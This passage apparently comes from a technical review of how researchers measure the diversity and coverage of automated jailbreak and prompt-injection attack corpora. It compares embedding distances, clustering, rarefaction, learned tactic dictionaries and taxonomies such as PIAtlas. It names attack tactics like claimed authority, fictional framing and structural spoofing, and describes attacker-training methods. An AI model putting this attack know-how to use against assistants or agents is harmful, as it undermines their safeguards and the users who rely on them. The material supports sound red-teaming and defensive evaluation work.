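A different problem arises when attacks stray from their assigned goal. In one experiment, Beutel and colleagues trained attackers against GPT-4 Turbo, with three training runs per method, and counted an attack as successful if OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the reply. By that measure, the attackers with a diversity reward succeeded about 80% of the time, but only 3% of their attacks achieved the assigned goal. If an attack drifts to another subject, the projection removes the assigned subject but not the actual one, which then counts as style.

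The table gives the scores for this experiment. Overall diversity comes from the raw vectors and style diversity from the projected ones.

| Method | Overall diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with one example, no training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Trained for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Trained with a novelty reward from earlier work | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
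| Trained on specific goals | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Same, plus reward for differing from past attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| Same, but differing in style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

The two scores rank the methods the same way except in the last two rows, where each attacker does better on the score that resembles its own reward. The style score separated methods better in a second experiment, on prompt injection, where all four methods had an overall diversity between 0.20 and 0.23 but style diversity ranged from 0.50 to 0.78. However, the runs varied a lot, and the ranges 0.50 ± 0.14 and 0.62 ± 0.06 overlap.

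The untrained generator had the highest diversity in both experiments, with success rates of 1% and 2%. Prompts that do not work can vary in any way, so a diversity score needs to be reported with a success rate or computed only on successful attacks.

Beutel and colleagues also read the attacks and described those from the earlier novelty method as "fairly uniform to the human eye", despite diversity scores they considered fairly high. They found that an attacker could easily raise its score by adding arbitrary text, so they penalized long prompts.

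A variant of the same idea that takes less computation is to subtract the goal's vector from the attack's vector. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the embedding of the seed prompt from that of each successful attack rewritten from it, then averages the straight-line distances between the resulting vectors. This should measure how varied the rewriting was, but the subtraction can reintroduce differences in topic. If a generator turns two unrelated seeds into exactly the same attack, the distance between the two results is just the distance between the seeds, so the identical attacks would be scored as about 1.41 apart if the seeds' vectors are unit-length and at right angles. The paper's method with personas invented for ordinary users scored highest at 1.76, against 1.70 without personas, so the gap is small in any case.

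### Linear erasure

Song and colleagues labelled each attack with its intent, then used LEACE, a published method that learns from labelled examples which directions to remove. LEACE finds the smallest edit to the vectors after which no linear classifier (one that uses a weighted sum of the entries) can predict the intent better than it could without seeing the vector. In effect, it removes the directions along which the average vectors of the intents differ.

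LEACE works from the attacks themselves, so it can remove the topic even where a prompt doesn't use the goal's wording. But it only removes linear traces, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that, along one direction, all prompts for a film-ending intent sit at 0, while prompts for a travel intent are split evenly between +1 and −1. Both intents average 0, so LEACE leaves this direction unchanged, although the two would be easy to distinguish on a simple plot.

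The eraser can also remove information about tactics by mistake. If an attacker always uses fiction for weapons requests and always uses claimed authority for fraud, the average embeddings for these intents differ partly because of the tactics. LEACE removes that difference along with the topic, so the score no longer counts the variation that comes from matching tactics to intents. Fitting one eraser to the combined prompts of many attackers, as Song and colleagues did for their evaluation, reduces this problem because the attackers are unlikely to match tactics to intents in the same way.

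The number of intents one can erase is also limited, because an eraser for C intents can remove up to C − 1 directions from the embedding space. During training, Song and colleagues first fitted theirs to 104 intents in 3,072 dimensions, which leaves most of the space intact. For evaluation they used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which has only 384 dimensions, and AdvBench has 520 intents, so an eraser fitted to all of them could in principle remove everything. Most of the resulting scores are well above zero, so some variation survived, but Song and colleagues do not report how many directions they removed.

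### Comparing prompts within one intent

Researchers can avoid editing vectors by comparing only prompts that share an intent and averaging over intents, as Tava did. This requires reliable intent labels and at least two prompts per intent. It also misses templates that an attacker reuses across intents, so an attacker that applies the same ten good templates to every request scores as well as one that invents ten new approaches each time.

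Song and colleagues scored ten attackers within each intent and pooled across intents, with and without erasure. They halved the cosine distance, and for attacks that span several messages, they compared messages at the same position. The table shows six of the attackers on AdvBench. CoFiBreak is their own, and the others come from earlier work.

| Attacker | Within intent, raw | Pooled, raw | Within intent, erased | Pooled, erased |
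|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | 0.068 | 0.305 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| SEMA | 0.103 | 0.338 | 0.143 | 0.174 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 0.254 | 0.406 | 0.171 | 0.193 |
| Crescendo | 0.221 | 0.408 | 0.236 | 0.259 |
| TROJail | 0.243 | 0.393 | 0.350 | 0.340 |
| CoFiBreak | 0.274 | 0.372 | 0.344 | 0.363 |

ADV-LLM shows most clearly why diversity scores should control for intent. Its prompts for any one request are nearly identical, yet its raw pooled score is 82% of CoFiBreak's because the benchmark contains many topics. After erasure, its pooled score is about 1% of CoFiBreak's.

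Which attacker ranks first also depends on the score. Crescendo leads on the raw pooled score, TROJail on the erased within-intent score, and CoFiBreak on the other two. Jailbreak-R1 ranks second of the ten attackers on the raw pooled score and eighth after erasure.

Song and colleagues recommend the erased scores and use the pooled erased score for their main results. They trained their attacker with a reward for distance between erased vectors, so this score probably favours it, even though the reward used a different embedding model. On the raw within-intent score, their attacker leads the next one by only 0.274 to 0.269.

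Erased scores are also hard to compare between benchmarks. When the same ten attackers were tested on HarmBench instead of AdvBench, eight became less varied on the raw within-intent score, but all ten became more varied on the erased version. HarmBench has fewer intents (159 in this test), so the eraser may have removed less. Cosine similarity may also contribute because it rescales vectors. Once a large shared component is gone, the small differences that remain make up the whole vector and affect the score more.

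### Dependence on the embedding model

The scale of cosine similarity varies between embedding models. Song and colleagues tested two models on the same pairs of prompts, each pair sharing an intent but using different tactics, and found average similarities of 0.607 and 0.553. Switching from the first model to the second would therefore raise the mean distance from 0.393 to 0.447 even if the prompts stayed the same. The models also differ in how well they separate tactics, with OpenAI's doing somewhat better.

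Papers rarely use the same embedding model. Beutel and colleagues used OpenAI's older text-embedding-ada-002, while Song and colleagues trained with one model and evaluated with another. Using separate models is good practice because an attacker can learn to exploit the quirks of the model used to compute its reward.

Embedding models also have a maximum input length. By default, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 cuts off text after 256 word pieces, or roughly 200 words. If an attack puts its request after a long fictional framing, the request may not affect the vector at all. Fifty prompts that share this framing but make different requests would then have identical vectors.

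Even a good embedding model does not separate tactic from wording. Song and colleagues trained versions of their attacker with a reward for low word overlap in place of the embedding reward, and tested each version on 30 requests with five prompts per request. The raw within-intent distance was 0.259 with the embedding reward, 0.253 with a self-BLEU reward, 0.260 with an n-gram reward, and 0.177 with none of these. So rewarding low word overlap raised the embedding distance about as much as rewarding the distance itself. The new wording may have brought new framings with it, but the size of the distance between same-tactic prompts suggests that wording accounts for a good part of the gain. Scoring corpora that differ in only one layer at a time would test this more directly.

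### Average spread and nearest-neighbour spacing

Mean pairwise distance hides more than it seems to. If every vector has length 1 and m is their average, the mean cosine similarity over all pairs is

(n|m|² − 1) / (n − 1)

The score therefore depends only on the size of the corpus and the length of the average vector. Two tight clusters pointing in opposite directions have an average vector of length zero, and so do prompts spread evenly in every direction. Both corpora get the highest possible score, although the first consists of two prompts repeated many times. This is one reason to also group the vectors into clusters and count the clusters.

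Duplicates barely affect the mean distance either. Adding one copy of every prompt to a corpus of 1,000 lowers the mean by only 0.05% and leaves the Vendi score unchanged, but it reduces the nearest-neighbour distance to zero. Developers therefore need the nearest-neighbour score to find near-copies and the mean or the Vendi score to measure how broad the corpus is.

Nearest-neighbour distance, like self-BLEU, depends on corpus size, so a fair comparison needs samples of equal size. A narrow corpus can also score well if its prompts are evenly spaced within their small region.

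These studies often train attackers on one measure of distance and report another. Beutel and colleagues rewarded each attack for its distance from the most similar earlier attempt, but reported average similarity. Song and colleagues rewarded both the distance to the closest successful attack on the same request and the average distance to the 16 closest attacks from recent training. In this case, rewarding distance from near neighbours also spread out the whole set. Either reward alone raised the mean within-intent distance from 0.177 to about 0.22, and the two together raised it to 0.259.

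The score a paper used can't always be identified from its name. Deng and colleagues describe their "Distance_Nearest" score as the distance from each prompt to its nearest neighbour, but their formula measures average spread. It subtracts the vector of the most similar unsuccessful prompt from that of each successful prompt, then averages the distances between all pairs of the resulting vectors.

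## Counting clusters and learned tactics

Two tight clusters of prompts can have the same average distance between prompts as an even spread, so researchers sometimes count the kinds of attack in a corpus instead. They can cluster the prompts' embeddings and count the clusters. They can also have a language model describe each attack's tactic in words, then look for components that recur across the descriptions. Neither method needs a ready-made list of tactics, but the results of both depend largely on their settings.

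### From embeddings to a cluster count

To count clusters, researchers embed every prompt, choose a clustering algorithm and its settings, run it on the vectors, and count the resulting groups. Single linkage, one of the simplest algorithms, joins any two prompts whose distance is below a chosen threshold. Prompts connected by a chain of joins form one cluster.

Suppose a corpus has four intents, three tactics and two prompts for every combination, for a total of 24 prompts. Suppose also that the distance between every pair of prompts is the average that Song and colleagues found for that type of pair with the Qwen model: 0.295 for the same intent and tactic, 0.393 for the same intent only, and 0.608 for the same tactic only. If pairs that share neither are even further apart, the count depends on the threshold as follows.

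| Threshold | Clusters | Contents of each cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 24 | One prompt |
| 0.35 | 12 | Two prompts with the same intent and tactic |
| 0.50 | 4 | All six prompts for one intent |
| 0.65 | 1 | The whole corpus |

No threshold gives 3 clusters, the number of tactics, because prompts with the same intent merge before prompts with the same tactic. Removing intent from the embeddings before clustering might change that order. Real distances vary around these averages, so the count would change more gradually as the threshold changes.

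The number of clusters also depends on the clustering algorithm. Suppose prompts A and B are 0.2 apart, B and C are 0.2 apart, and A and C are 0.35 apart. At a threshold of 0.25, single linkage puts all three in one cluster. Complete linkage, which requires every pair in a cluster to be within the threshold, produces two. In a large corpus, single linkage can join very different attacks through a long chain of intermediate ones.

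One way to choose a threshold is to have people label a sample of pairs as "same tactic" or "different tactic", then pick the distance that best separates the two groups. If the groups overlap heavily, as the averages above suggest they would across intents, no threshold will give a reliable count of tactics.

K-means, another common algorithm, cannot count clusters if k is fixed, because k is the number of clusters and the researcher chooses it. The algorithm places k centres among the vectors, assigns each prompt to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its prompts, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. With k = 10, it divides a large corpus into 10 clusters whether the corpus contains 3 tactics or 300.

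K-means can still show how evenly a corpus is spread. If one of ten clusters holds 91% of the prompts and the other nine hold 1% each, the effective number of clusters is about 1.65. But k-means often splits a large, dense group between several centres, which makes a narrow corpus look more even than it is. A better way to compare corpora is to fit the clusters once, on a pool of prompts from all of them, and count how many of the k clusters contain prompts from each corpus.

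### Why counts grow with the sample

A larger sample usually contains more kinds of attack, even if the generator stays the same. Suppose a generator uses one tactic 90% of the time and ten others 1% of the time each. The expected number of tactics in n attacks is

(1 − 0.1ⁿ) + 10 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

This is about 2 for 10 attacks, 7 for 100 and 11 for 1,000. A developer who compared a sample of 10 with a sample of 1,000 from the same generator might think that the larger sample came from a different generator that was over five times as varied.

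Rarefaction corrects for this. Ecologists use it to compare species counts from samples of different sizes, and it estimates how many kinds a corpus would have contained if it had been smaller. If a corpus has N attacks, of which Nᵢ are of kind i, then the expected number of kinds in a random subset of n attacks is

E[Sₙ] = Σ [1 − C(N − Nᵢ, n) / C(N, n)], summed over every kind i

C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n attacks from N. The fraction is the chance that the subset contains no attacks of kind i, so each term is the chance that it contains at least one.

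Suppose corpus A has 100 attacks, 90 of one kind and one each of ten other kinds. Corpus B has 20 attacks, four each of five kinds. A has more kinds (11 versus 5), but B is more varied at equal sample size. A random subset of 20 attacks from A always includes the most common kind and has a 20% chance of including each rare kind, so it has 1 + 10 × 0.2 = 3 kinds on average, compared with 5 in B.

The kinds need to stay fixed while the sample size changes. If researchers cluster each subset separately with single linkage, the count can fall as the sample grows, because a new prompt may land between two clusters and join them.

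### How much a generator has left to show

The Good-Turing estimate looks ahead to attacks that the generator has yet to write. It estimates the unseen mass, the probability that the next attack will be of a kind not yet in the sample:

unseen mass ≈ f₁ / N

Here f₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once. For corpus A, the estimate is 10/100, or 10%. The estimate also equals the height of the last step of the rarefaction curve, because removing one attack at random loses a kind only if that attack was its sole example, which has probability f₁/N.

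The estimate is a probability, so it doesn't give the number of missing kinds. An unseen mass of 10% could be a few dozen uncommon tactics or thousands of very rare ones. Small samples also make the estimate unreliable. Corpus B has no kind that appears only once, so its estimate is zero, but a tactic that the generator uses 3% of the time has a 54% chance of not appearing in 20 attacks.

Both methods treat the corpus as a random sample from one generator, and common ways of preparing a corpus break that assumption. If a developer rewrites each successful attack five times, almost no kind appears only once and the estimate falls to nearly zero. If the developer removes near-copies until each kind appears exactly once, the estimate rises to 100%. A corpus collected during reinforcement learning mixes attacks from many versions of the generator. The estimate is therefore most useful on a fresh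 sample from a finished generator, before anyone rewrites or filters the attacks.

Even then, rarefaction and the Good-Turing estimate describe only what this generator would still produce, not which attacks exist. Suppose a generator attacks the film guide only with quizzes and fictional scenes. After 10,000 prompts its estimated unseen mass might be zero, meaning that more prompts from it would probably add no new kinds. A different attacker could still get the ending out of the guide with a translated request.

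### Comparing attackers at equal numbers of successes

Song and colleagues used rarefaction to compare CoFiBreak with earlier attackers on HarmBench. They put each attacker's successful attacks in 80 random orders and averaged the number of distinct tactics seen after each attack, which estimates the same quantity as the formula above. The attackers' success rates differed; against Claude Opus 4.6, CoFiBreak succeeded on the first attempt for 13.2% of requests and SEMA, an earlier attacker, for 6.3%.

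At equal numbers of successes, Song and colleagues found 1.9 times as many distinct tactics for CoFiBreak as for SEMA against GPT-5-mini, 1.6 times as many against Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.0 times as many against Gemini 3.1 Pro. SEMA, which they call the strongest baseline because of its attack performance, was the least varied of the earlier multi-turn attackers on their embedding measure, so the ratios would probably be smaller against a more varied attacker. CoFiBreak still had more distinct tactics than all five attackers in the comparison, wherever they had enough successes to compare.

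The tactics in this test came from a fixed list of 397, not from clusters. For each message in an attack, an embedding model retrieved the 20 closest entries, and GPT-4o-mini selected the ones that applied. It had to quote at least 15 characters of the message as evidence for each label. Song and colleagues did not merge similar entries, so two near-synonyms on the list could count as two tactics.

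An attack can have several labels in this test. The rarefaction formula still works if Nᵢ is the number of attacks that use tactic i. The Good-Turing ratio then estimates the average number of new tactics the next attack would add, instead of the probability that it adds a new tactic.

### How a strategy dictionary is built

Clustering usually puts each prompt in one group, even though an attack can combine several tactics. Embeddings of whole prompts also vary with details of the attacker's task, such as account numbers and email addresses. A strategy dictionary ("strategy" here means tactic) is meant to avoid both problems by analysing descriptions of the attacks.

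*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a dictionary in RETA, a method for training agents to resist prompt injection. *PIPETTE* (2026), by the same four researchers, uses a close variant. Both systems reward an attacker for tactics that the dictionary explains poorly, and both papers report that agents became more robust after training on the resulting attacks.

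First, a language model reads an injection, gives its tactic a short name, and explains how it diverts the agent. PIPETTE instructs the model to leave out the attacker's particular goal and the surface wording, and lets it write several descriptions of one injection, each with a quotation from the text.

An embedding model then turns each explanation into a vector of length 1. These vectors form the columns of a matrix X. Dictionary learning looks for a smaller set of vectors, the columns of a matrix D, that can be combined to reproduce X:

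minimize ½‖X − DΓ‖² + α × Σ|Γ|, where no column of D is longer than 1

Each column of D is a reusable component, and Γ gives the amount of each component in each explanation. The first term measures the error in reconstructing the explanations from these components. The second term sums the absolute values in Γ, which favours using only a few components per explanation. Both systems use 32 components.

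The components are only vectors at this stage, so they need names. For each component dₖ, both systems find a small set of the original explanations that reproduces it:

minimize ½‖dₖ − Xβ‖² + λ × Σ|β|

A language model then writes a name and a description based on the explanations with the largest weights in β. RETA uses the top five. PIPETTE also merges components whose descriptions are nearly the same.

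### How the dictionary scores a new attack

To score a new attack, the system describes and embeds it in the same way, giving a vector x, and looks for the components that best reproduce it:

minimize ½‖x − Dγ‖² + λ × Σ|γ|

Suppose the dictionary has two components, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and λ is close to zero. An attack at (0.6, 0.8, 0) is a mixture of the two, with weights 0.6 and 0.8, so the dictionary reproduces it fully. For an attack at (0, 0.6, 0.8), the best fit is 0.6 of the second component, which misses everything in the third direction. The calculation still returns the second component as the best match, although most of the attack is new.

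For this reason, neither system relies on the weights alone. A second language model receives the descriptions of the highest-weighted components and rates from 1 to 5 how completely they explain the attack. The explainability score is

ES = (rating − 1) / 4

so 0 means that the dictionary explains almost nothing and 1 means that it explains the attack fully. If PIPETTE has several descriptions of one attack, it averages their scores.

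He and colleagues set RETA's diversity reward to 1 − ES. In PIPETTE, He and colleagues use

coverage reward = Φ × (1 − ES)

where Φ is 1 if the injection worked and 0 if it failed. A failed injection can therefore earn diversity reward in RETA but not in PIPETTE. RETA discourages useless novelty by giving success a larger weight than diversity.

The dictionary also has to change during training, or the attacker could find one tactic outside it and repeat that tactic indefinitely. RETA rebuilds its dictionary every 50 training steps and PIPETTE every 25. Each adds successful attacks that scored below 0.5 when they appeared, and keeps the earlier descriptions so that the attacker can't earn the reward by returning to an old tactic. Between rebuilds, however, the attacker can still earn the reward by repeating a new tactic.

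### What the grader counts as new

PIPETTE instructs its grading model to split an attack into parts and give each critical part a weight of 2 and each other part a weight of 1. The grader then divides the combined weight of the parts that match known components by the total weight.

| Share of weight matched | Rating |
|---|---|
| At least 0.95 | 5 |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 4 |
| 0.75 to 0.85 | 3 |
| 0.30 to 0.75 | 2 |
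| Below 0.30 | 1 |

The rating drops by one, to no lower than 1, if any critical part has no match.

Suppose an attack has two critical parts and one minor part. If known components match one critical part and the minor part, the share is 3/5. The rating drops from 2 to 1 because a critical part is unmatched, so ES is 0. The attack counts as entirely new even though dictionary components account for more than half of it. If only the minor part is unmatched, the share is 4/5, the rating is 3 and ES is 0.5. The attacker gets half the maximum novelty reward for a change that the grader labels minor.

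### Using the score to compare corpora

A high explainability score can be desirable or undesirable, depending on which attacks supply the dictionary. In PIPETTE, He and colleagues built dictionaries from the successful attacks of three attackers and tested how well each dictionary explained ChatInject, a published family of injections that the attackers had not trained on. Here a higher score means the corpus covers more of what the unseen attacks do. The dictionaries from RL-Hammer, an earlier attacker, levelled off at about 0.20 with Qwen3-4B as the target and 0.35 with Llama-3.1-8B. PIPETTE's dictionaries later reached about 0.60 and 0.77 on the same targets.

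The comparison did not match the attackers' numbers of successes. By the end of training, PIPETTE had 8,299 successes on the Qwen model, almost twice RL-Hammer's 4,282. This difference is unlikely to fully explain the scores, though, because PISmith, the third attacker, collected 7,132 successes on that model and its scores still stagnated or drifted down after the first two rebuilds. Unlike a count of distinct tactics, a dictionary's score can fall as attacks accumulate, because the dictionary has only 32 components and repeated attacks may take up more of them.

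For RETA, He and colleagues reversed the comparison. They built one fixed reference dictionary from existing attacks and measured how well it explained new attacks from successive 50-step phases of training. A lower score means that the new attacks are further from the reference set. From the first phase to the last, the average score rose from 0.797 to 0.860 without the diversity reward but fell from 0.777 to 0.659 with it, which suggests that the reward worked as intended. The new attacks could still resemble one another, because a thousand copies of one unfamiliar tactic would all score close to zero.

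### Dependence on the describing model

Both systems use Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, to write the descriptions. The dictionary may split one tactic into two components if the model explains it in two quite different ways, or merge two tactics if the model describes both in the same vague terms. The model may also include details of the attacker's task despite instructions to omit them, in which case the topic influences the score again. Neither paper reports a test of how often these errors occur.

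The rating depends on another model, Qwen3-14B, and PIPETTE acknowledges that this model's ratings have not been checked against human labels. The same describing and grading models helped train PIPETTE's attacker, so the attacker's higher scores on ChatInject could partly reflect those models' biases. A fairer test would repeat the comparison with different models or human judges.

Scores from the two systems are not directly comparable either, because RETA embeds the descriptions with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and PIPETTE with Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B.

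The number of components is a setting, like k in k-means, so a dictionary of 32 components is not evidence of 32 tactics. For RETA, He and colleagues tried 16, 32 and 64 components and saw similar results. The choice is therefore less of a concern for training an attacker, but the results give little indication of how many tactics the attacks contain.

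## Coverage of harm-category and tactic taxonomies

Clusters and learned dictionaries can group the attacks that a corpus contains, but they give no sign of what it lacks. To find gaps, researchers compare the corpus with a taxonomy, a list of harm categories or tactics that somebody drew up in advance. Coverage is then a simple fraction:

coverage = listed units with at least one qualifying prompt / all listed units

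The fraction depends heavily on which prompts qualify and on how finely the list divides attacks.

### Counting every prompt or only the successful ones

Suppose a taxonomy lists five tactics for attacking the film guide. A corpus uses all five, but only two ever get the guide to reveal the ending. Coverage is 5/5 if every prompt counts and 2/5 if only successful prompts count. The first figure measures how many of the tactics developers can test or train against. The second also depends on which model is attacked.

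The two figures can be far apart in practice. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) builds a prompt-injection attacker around PIAtlas, its own taxonomy of 6 classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques ("technique" here means tactic). In each test scenario, a language model writes one injection per sub-technique and then reworks the ones that failed, stopping at the first success, so a complete pass attempts all 132 sub-techniques. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that pairs ordinary user tasks with attacker goals, AutoPI's successful injections against the open model Qwen3.6-35B covered 78 sub-techniques (59%) and 31 of the 34 techniques.

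Against Claude Haiku 5.5, a more robust model, the same attacker succeeded in only 6 of 97 scenarios and covered 9 techniques. Some of the drop came from a stricter labelling rule for Haiku, but six successes could not have covered much of the list in any case.

AutoPI stops at the first success, so it tries later techniques only in scenarios where all the earlier ones have failed. The model may therefore be vulnerable to a technique that has no recorded successes. Most forms of obfuscation come near the end of the order, so their share of the successes is probably too low.

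Counting successes is still useful, because an attacker needs only one technique that works. If R(c) is the share of scenarios in which a model withstands the best attacks of class c, then

robustness = min R(c) over all classes c

A test that leaves out some classes takes the minimum over fewer values, so it can overstate the true minimum but never understate it. Damianakis and Psounis illustrate this with figures from a Google DeepMind report. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use one form of structural spoofing (disguising the injected text as another part of the conversation).

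### When success rate and coverage disagree

An attacker that succeeds more often can still find fewer kinds of weakness. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra et al., 2026) describes a system that searches for prompt-injection weaknesses in agents. Each test combines a consequence (such as an unauthorized payment), an injection method, and an environment that contains the injection (such as a mailbox or calendar). Each combination that succeeds at least once counts as one unique vulnerability.

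ASPIRE has two components that propose tests. The explore component looks for untried consequences and environments, while the exploit component repeats and extends tests that look promising. ASPIRE was run with each component alone and then with both together. The success rate is the share of executed tests that achieved their intended consequence.

| Search | Success rate | Unique vulnerabilities |
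|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

If the first two searches ran the same number of tests, the exploit-only search had almost four times as many successes for each vulnerability it found. Its higher success rate came from returning to the same few vulnerabilities.

AutoPI shows a similar trade-off. One version works through the taxonomy, while another only rewrites AgentDojo's attack template. With up to 529 attempts per scenario, the rewriting version broke 67.0% of scenarios using 20 techniques, and the taxonomy version broke 42.9% using 31.

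ASPIRE's figure is a count, not a coverage percentage, because the system generates new consequences as it runs and has no fixed list to divide by. The explore component is instructed not to propose a consequence that merely renames an old one, but a language model judges what counts as a renaming. Any renamings it misses would inflate the count.

### Entropy and the effective number of tactics

Coverage gives a tactic the same credit whether a corpus uses it once or a thousand times. Entropy, which also underlies the n-gram and Vendi scores, reflects the proportions. If pᵢ is the share of prompts that use tactic i, and the list has K tactics, then

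H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

normalised entropy = H / log₂ K

effective number = 2ᴴ

With base-2 logarithms, H is in bits. Suppose a list has four tactics. A corpus that uses them equally has an entropy of 2 bits, a normalised entropy of 1 and an effective number of 4. If one tactic accounts for 97% of the prompts and the other three for 1% each, coverage is still 4/4, but the entropy falls to 0.24 bits and the effective number to 1.2.

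*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the effective number to compare two attackers. Its method, Self-RedTeam, trains one model as both attacker and defender, so the defence changes as the attacks do. The comparison attacker was trained against a fixed defender. GPT-4o then sorted the attacks using a published list of 35 tactics. The entropies below are calculated from the effective numbers.

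| | Fixed defender | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the most common tactic | 86.3% | At most 30% |
| Effective number of tactics | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| Entropy | About 0.9 bits | About 2.2 bits |
| Normalised entropy | 0.18 | 0.43 |

Plain coverage might have missed this difference. If each attack received one label, an effective number of 1.9 is possible only if the remaining 13.7% of the fixed-defender attacks used at least five other tactics, so that attacker reached at least six. The self-play attacker's effective number shows only that it reached at least five, although it may well have reached more.

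The result agrees with Tava's finding that an attacker narrowed sooner against a frozen defender. But self-play still produced an uneven spread, with 4.6 effective tactics out of a list of 35.

Normalised entropy is hard to interpret unless K is stated. A corpus with only two tactics, equally common, scores the maximum of 1 if K is the number of tactics found in the corpus, but 0.19 if K is the number of tactics in a 35-tactic taxonomy.

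ASPIRE reports a normalised entropy of 0.903 and a Gini-Simpson index of 0.736 for the consequences of its confirmed vulnerabilities. The Gini-Simpson index is 1 − Σ pᵢ², the chance that two randomly chosen vulnerabilities have different consequences. The paper also counts 43 consequences, but with 43 categories and an index of 0.736, normalised entropy could not exceed about 0.67. The calculation must have grouped the consequences more broadly or averaged over smaller sets, so 0.903 does not describe how evenly the attacks covered the 43 consequences.

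### Grids of harm category and tactic

A corpus can reach every harm category and every tactic while leaving out most combinations of the two. Suppose a corpus of 300 prompts tests the three assistants from the public exercise with three tactics:

| | Fiction | Quiz | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film guide | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Travel adviser | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Meal planner | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Coverage is 3/3 for assistants and 3/3 for tactics, but only 3/9 for cells. Normalised entropy has the same problem when computed for one axis at a time, since it is 1 for each axis but 0.5 over the nine cells. A film guide trained on this corpus would be trained on no quizzes or translated requests that try to extract a spoiler.

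The problem grows with the grid. Filling every row and column of a 10-by-10 grid takes as few as 10 of its 100 cells.

ASPIRE's tests of three defences show the effect in real data. Spotlighting marks text from untrusted sources, PI-Guard screens it for injections, and MELON reruns the task with the user's request masked, to find actions that do not depend on that request. The success rates are averages over seven test domains.

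| Defence | Success rate | Injection methods that worked | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 6 | 96 |
| Spotlighting | 41.8% | 6 | 89 |
| MELON | 42.3% | 6 | 78 |
| PI-Guard | 36.8% | 6 | 84 |

Each defence eliminated some of the combinations that had worked. A count of methods alone would miss this and suggest that the defences had no effect, because all six methods still worked in at least one combination. MELON eliminated the most combinations, although it lowered the success rate the least.

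The best-known grid for attack prompts comes from Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, in *Rainbow Teaming*, published in 2024. They crossed ten risk categories with ten attack styles and searched for one strong prompt per cell. Each round of the search works as follows:

1. Pick a stored prompt at random, and pick a different cell to fill, favouring cells whose current prompts work poorly.
2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt twice, first for the new risk category and then for the new attack style.
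3. Discard the result if its wording is too close to the original, as measured by BLEU.
4. Send the new prompt to the target, and have a judge model compare the reply with the one that the cell's current prompt drew.
5. Keep whichever prompt drew the more unsafe reply.

After 2,000 rounds against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, GPT-4 judged about 92% of the 100 stored prompts successful. Because each cell holds exactly one prompt, this success rate is also the share of cells with a successful prompt, though in most corpora the two are separate figures.

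That reading holds only if every prompt belongs in its cell. Samvelyan and colleagues choose the cell first and ask the model to write a prompt for it, without using a classifier to check the result. They reasonably argue that classifiers make mistakes and that a model choosing its own categories might neglect some entirely. But a prompt written in another attack style still fills the cell it was meant for. One of their two success measures, based on the safeguard model Llama Guard, requires a reply that violates the assigned risk category. This partly checks the prompt's risk category but not its attack style.

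Grids become impractical as researchers add axes. *STEPSAFE* (Gu, Gao et al., 2026) describes unsafe agent behaviour along four axes with 12, 10, 10 and 8 categories. That makes 40 categories but 9,600 combinations, and as few as 12 examples could include all 40 categories. *STEPSAFE* uses language models to write new examples for categories that have too few verified violations or where its safety monitor makes mistakes. Requiring several examples per category is a stricter test than requiring one, but it doesn't ensure that the categories occur in varied combinations.

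Some empty cells are also harmless because the combination is impossible. An injection in a calendar entry cannot affect an agent that never reads calendars. Leaving impossible cells in the denominator makes full coverage unreachable, but removing them requires someone to decide which are impossible. Published coverage figures are easier to compare if researchers state which cells they removed.

### AutoPI against other attackers

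Damianakis and Psounis compared AutoPI with three other recent attackers on AgentDojo, using Qwen3.6-35B as the target. PIMiner draws on a library of strategies that it collects beforehand, Climbing the Hill (CtH) trains an attacker by reinforcement learning, and AutoDojo has a language model improve its injections step by step. Their table also includes the version of AutoPI that only rewrites AgentDojo's template, and the unchanged template.

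| Attacker | Classes (of 6) | Techniques (of 34) | Sub-techniques (of 132) | Techniques in 98 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, taxonomy version | 6 | 31 | 78 | 22.9 |
| PIMiner | 6 | 22 | 48 | 20.4 |
| CtH | 6 | 21 | 38 | 16.5 |
| AutoDojo | 5 | 21 | 38 | 18.9 |
| AutoPI, rewriting version | 5 | 20 | 35 | 14.9 |
| Unchanged template | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

The last column uses rarefaction to compare the attackers at 98 successes each. AutoPI still leads, but by 2.5 techniques instead of the nine in the full count. The gap narrows because many of AutoPI's extra techniques appear in only a few successes, so a sample of 98 often misses them. For example, only 16 of its successes used any form of scenario framing (fiction, games, personas or simulations). AutoPI's lead over PIMiner and CtH in the full count cannot be due to a larger sample, because both broke more scenarios than AutoPI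 did.

The template also lowers AutoPI's technique count in this comparison. AutoPI tries it first in every scenario, so 98 of its roughly 400 successes are the same text with a different goal filled in. When the researchers left out the scenarios where the template succeeds and compared 132 successes from each method, AutoPI averaged 26.0 techniques and PIMiner 20.8.

The other attackers relied more heavily on a few techniques. More than 99% of CtH's successes contained a claim of authority, whereas no technique appeared in more than 72% of AutoPI's. Developers who trained on CtH's successes would have almost no examples without that claim.

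Damianakis and Psounis found that AutoPI's successful injections cover more of the taxonomy. They did not train a defender on any of these corpora, so their results don't show that training on AutoPI's injections would make a model more robust.

### How the level of detail changes the percentage

The same set of AutoPI successes covers 100% of the taxonomy's classes, 91% of its techniques and 59% of its sub-techniques. AutoPI, PIMiner and CtH all cover every class, so their coverage differs only at the finer levels.

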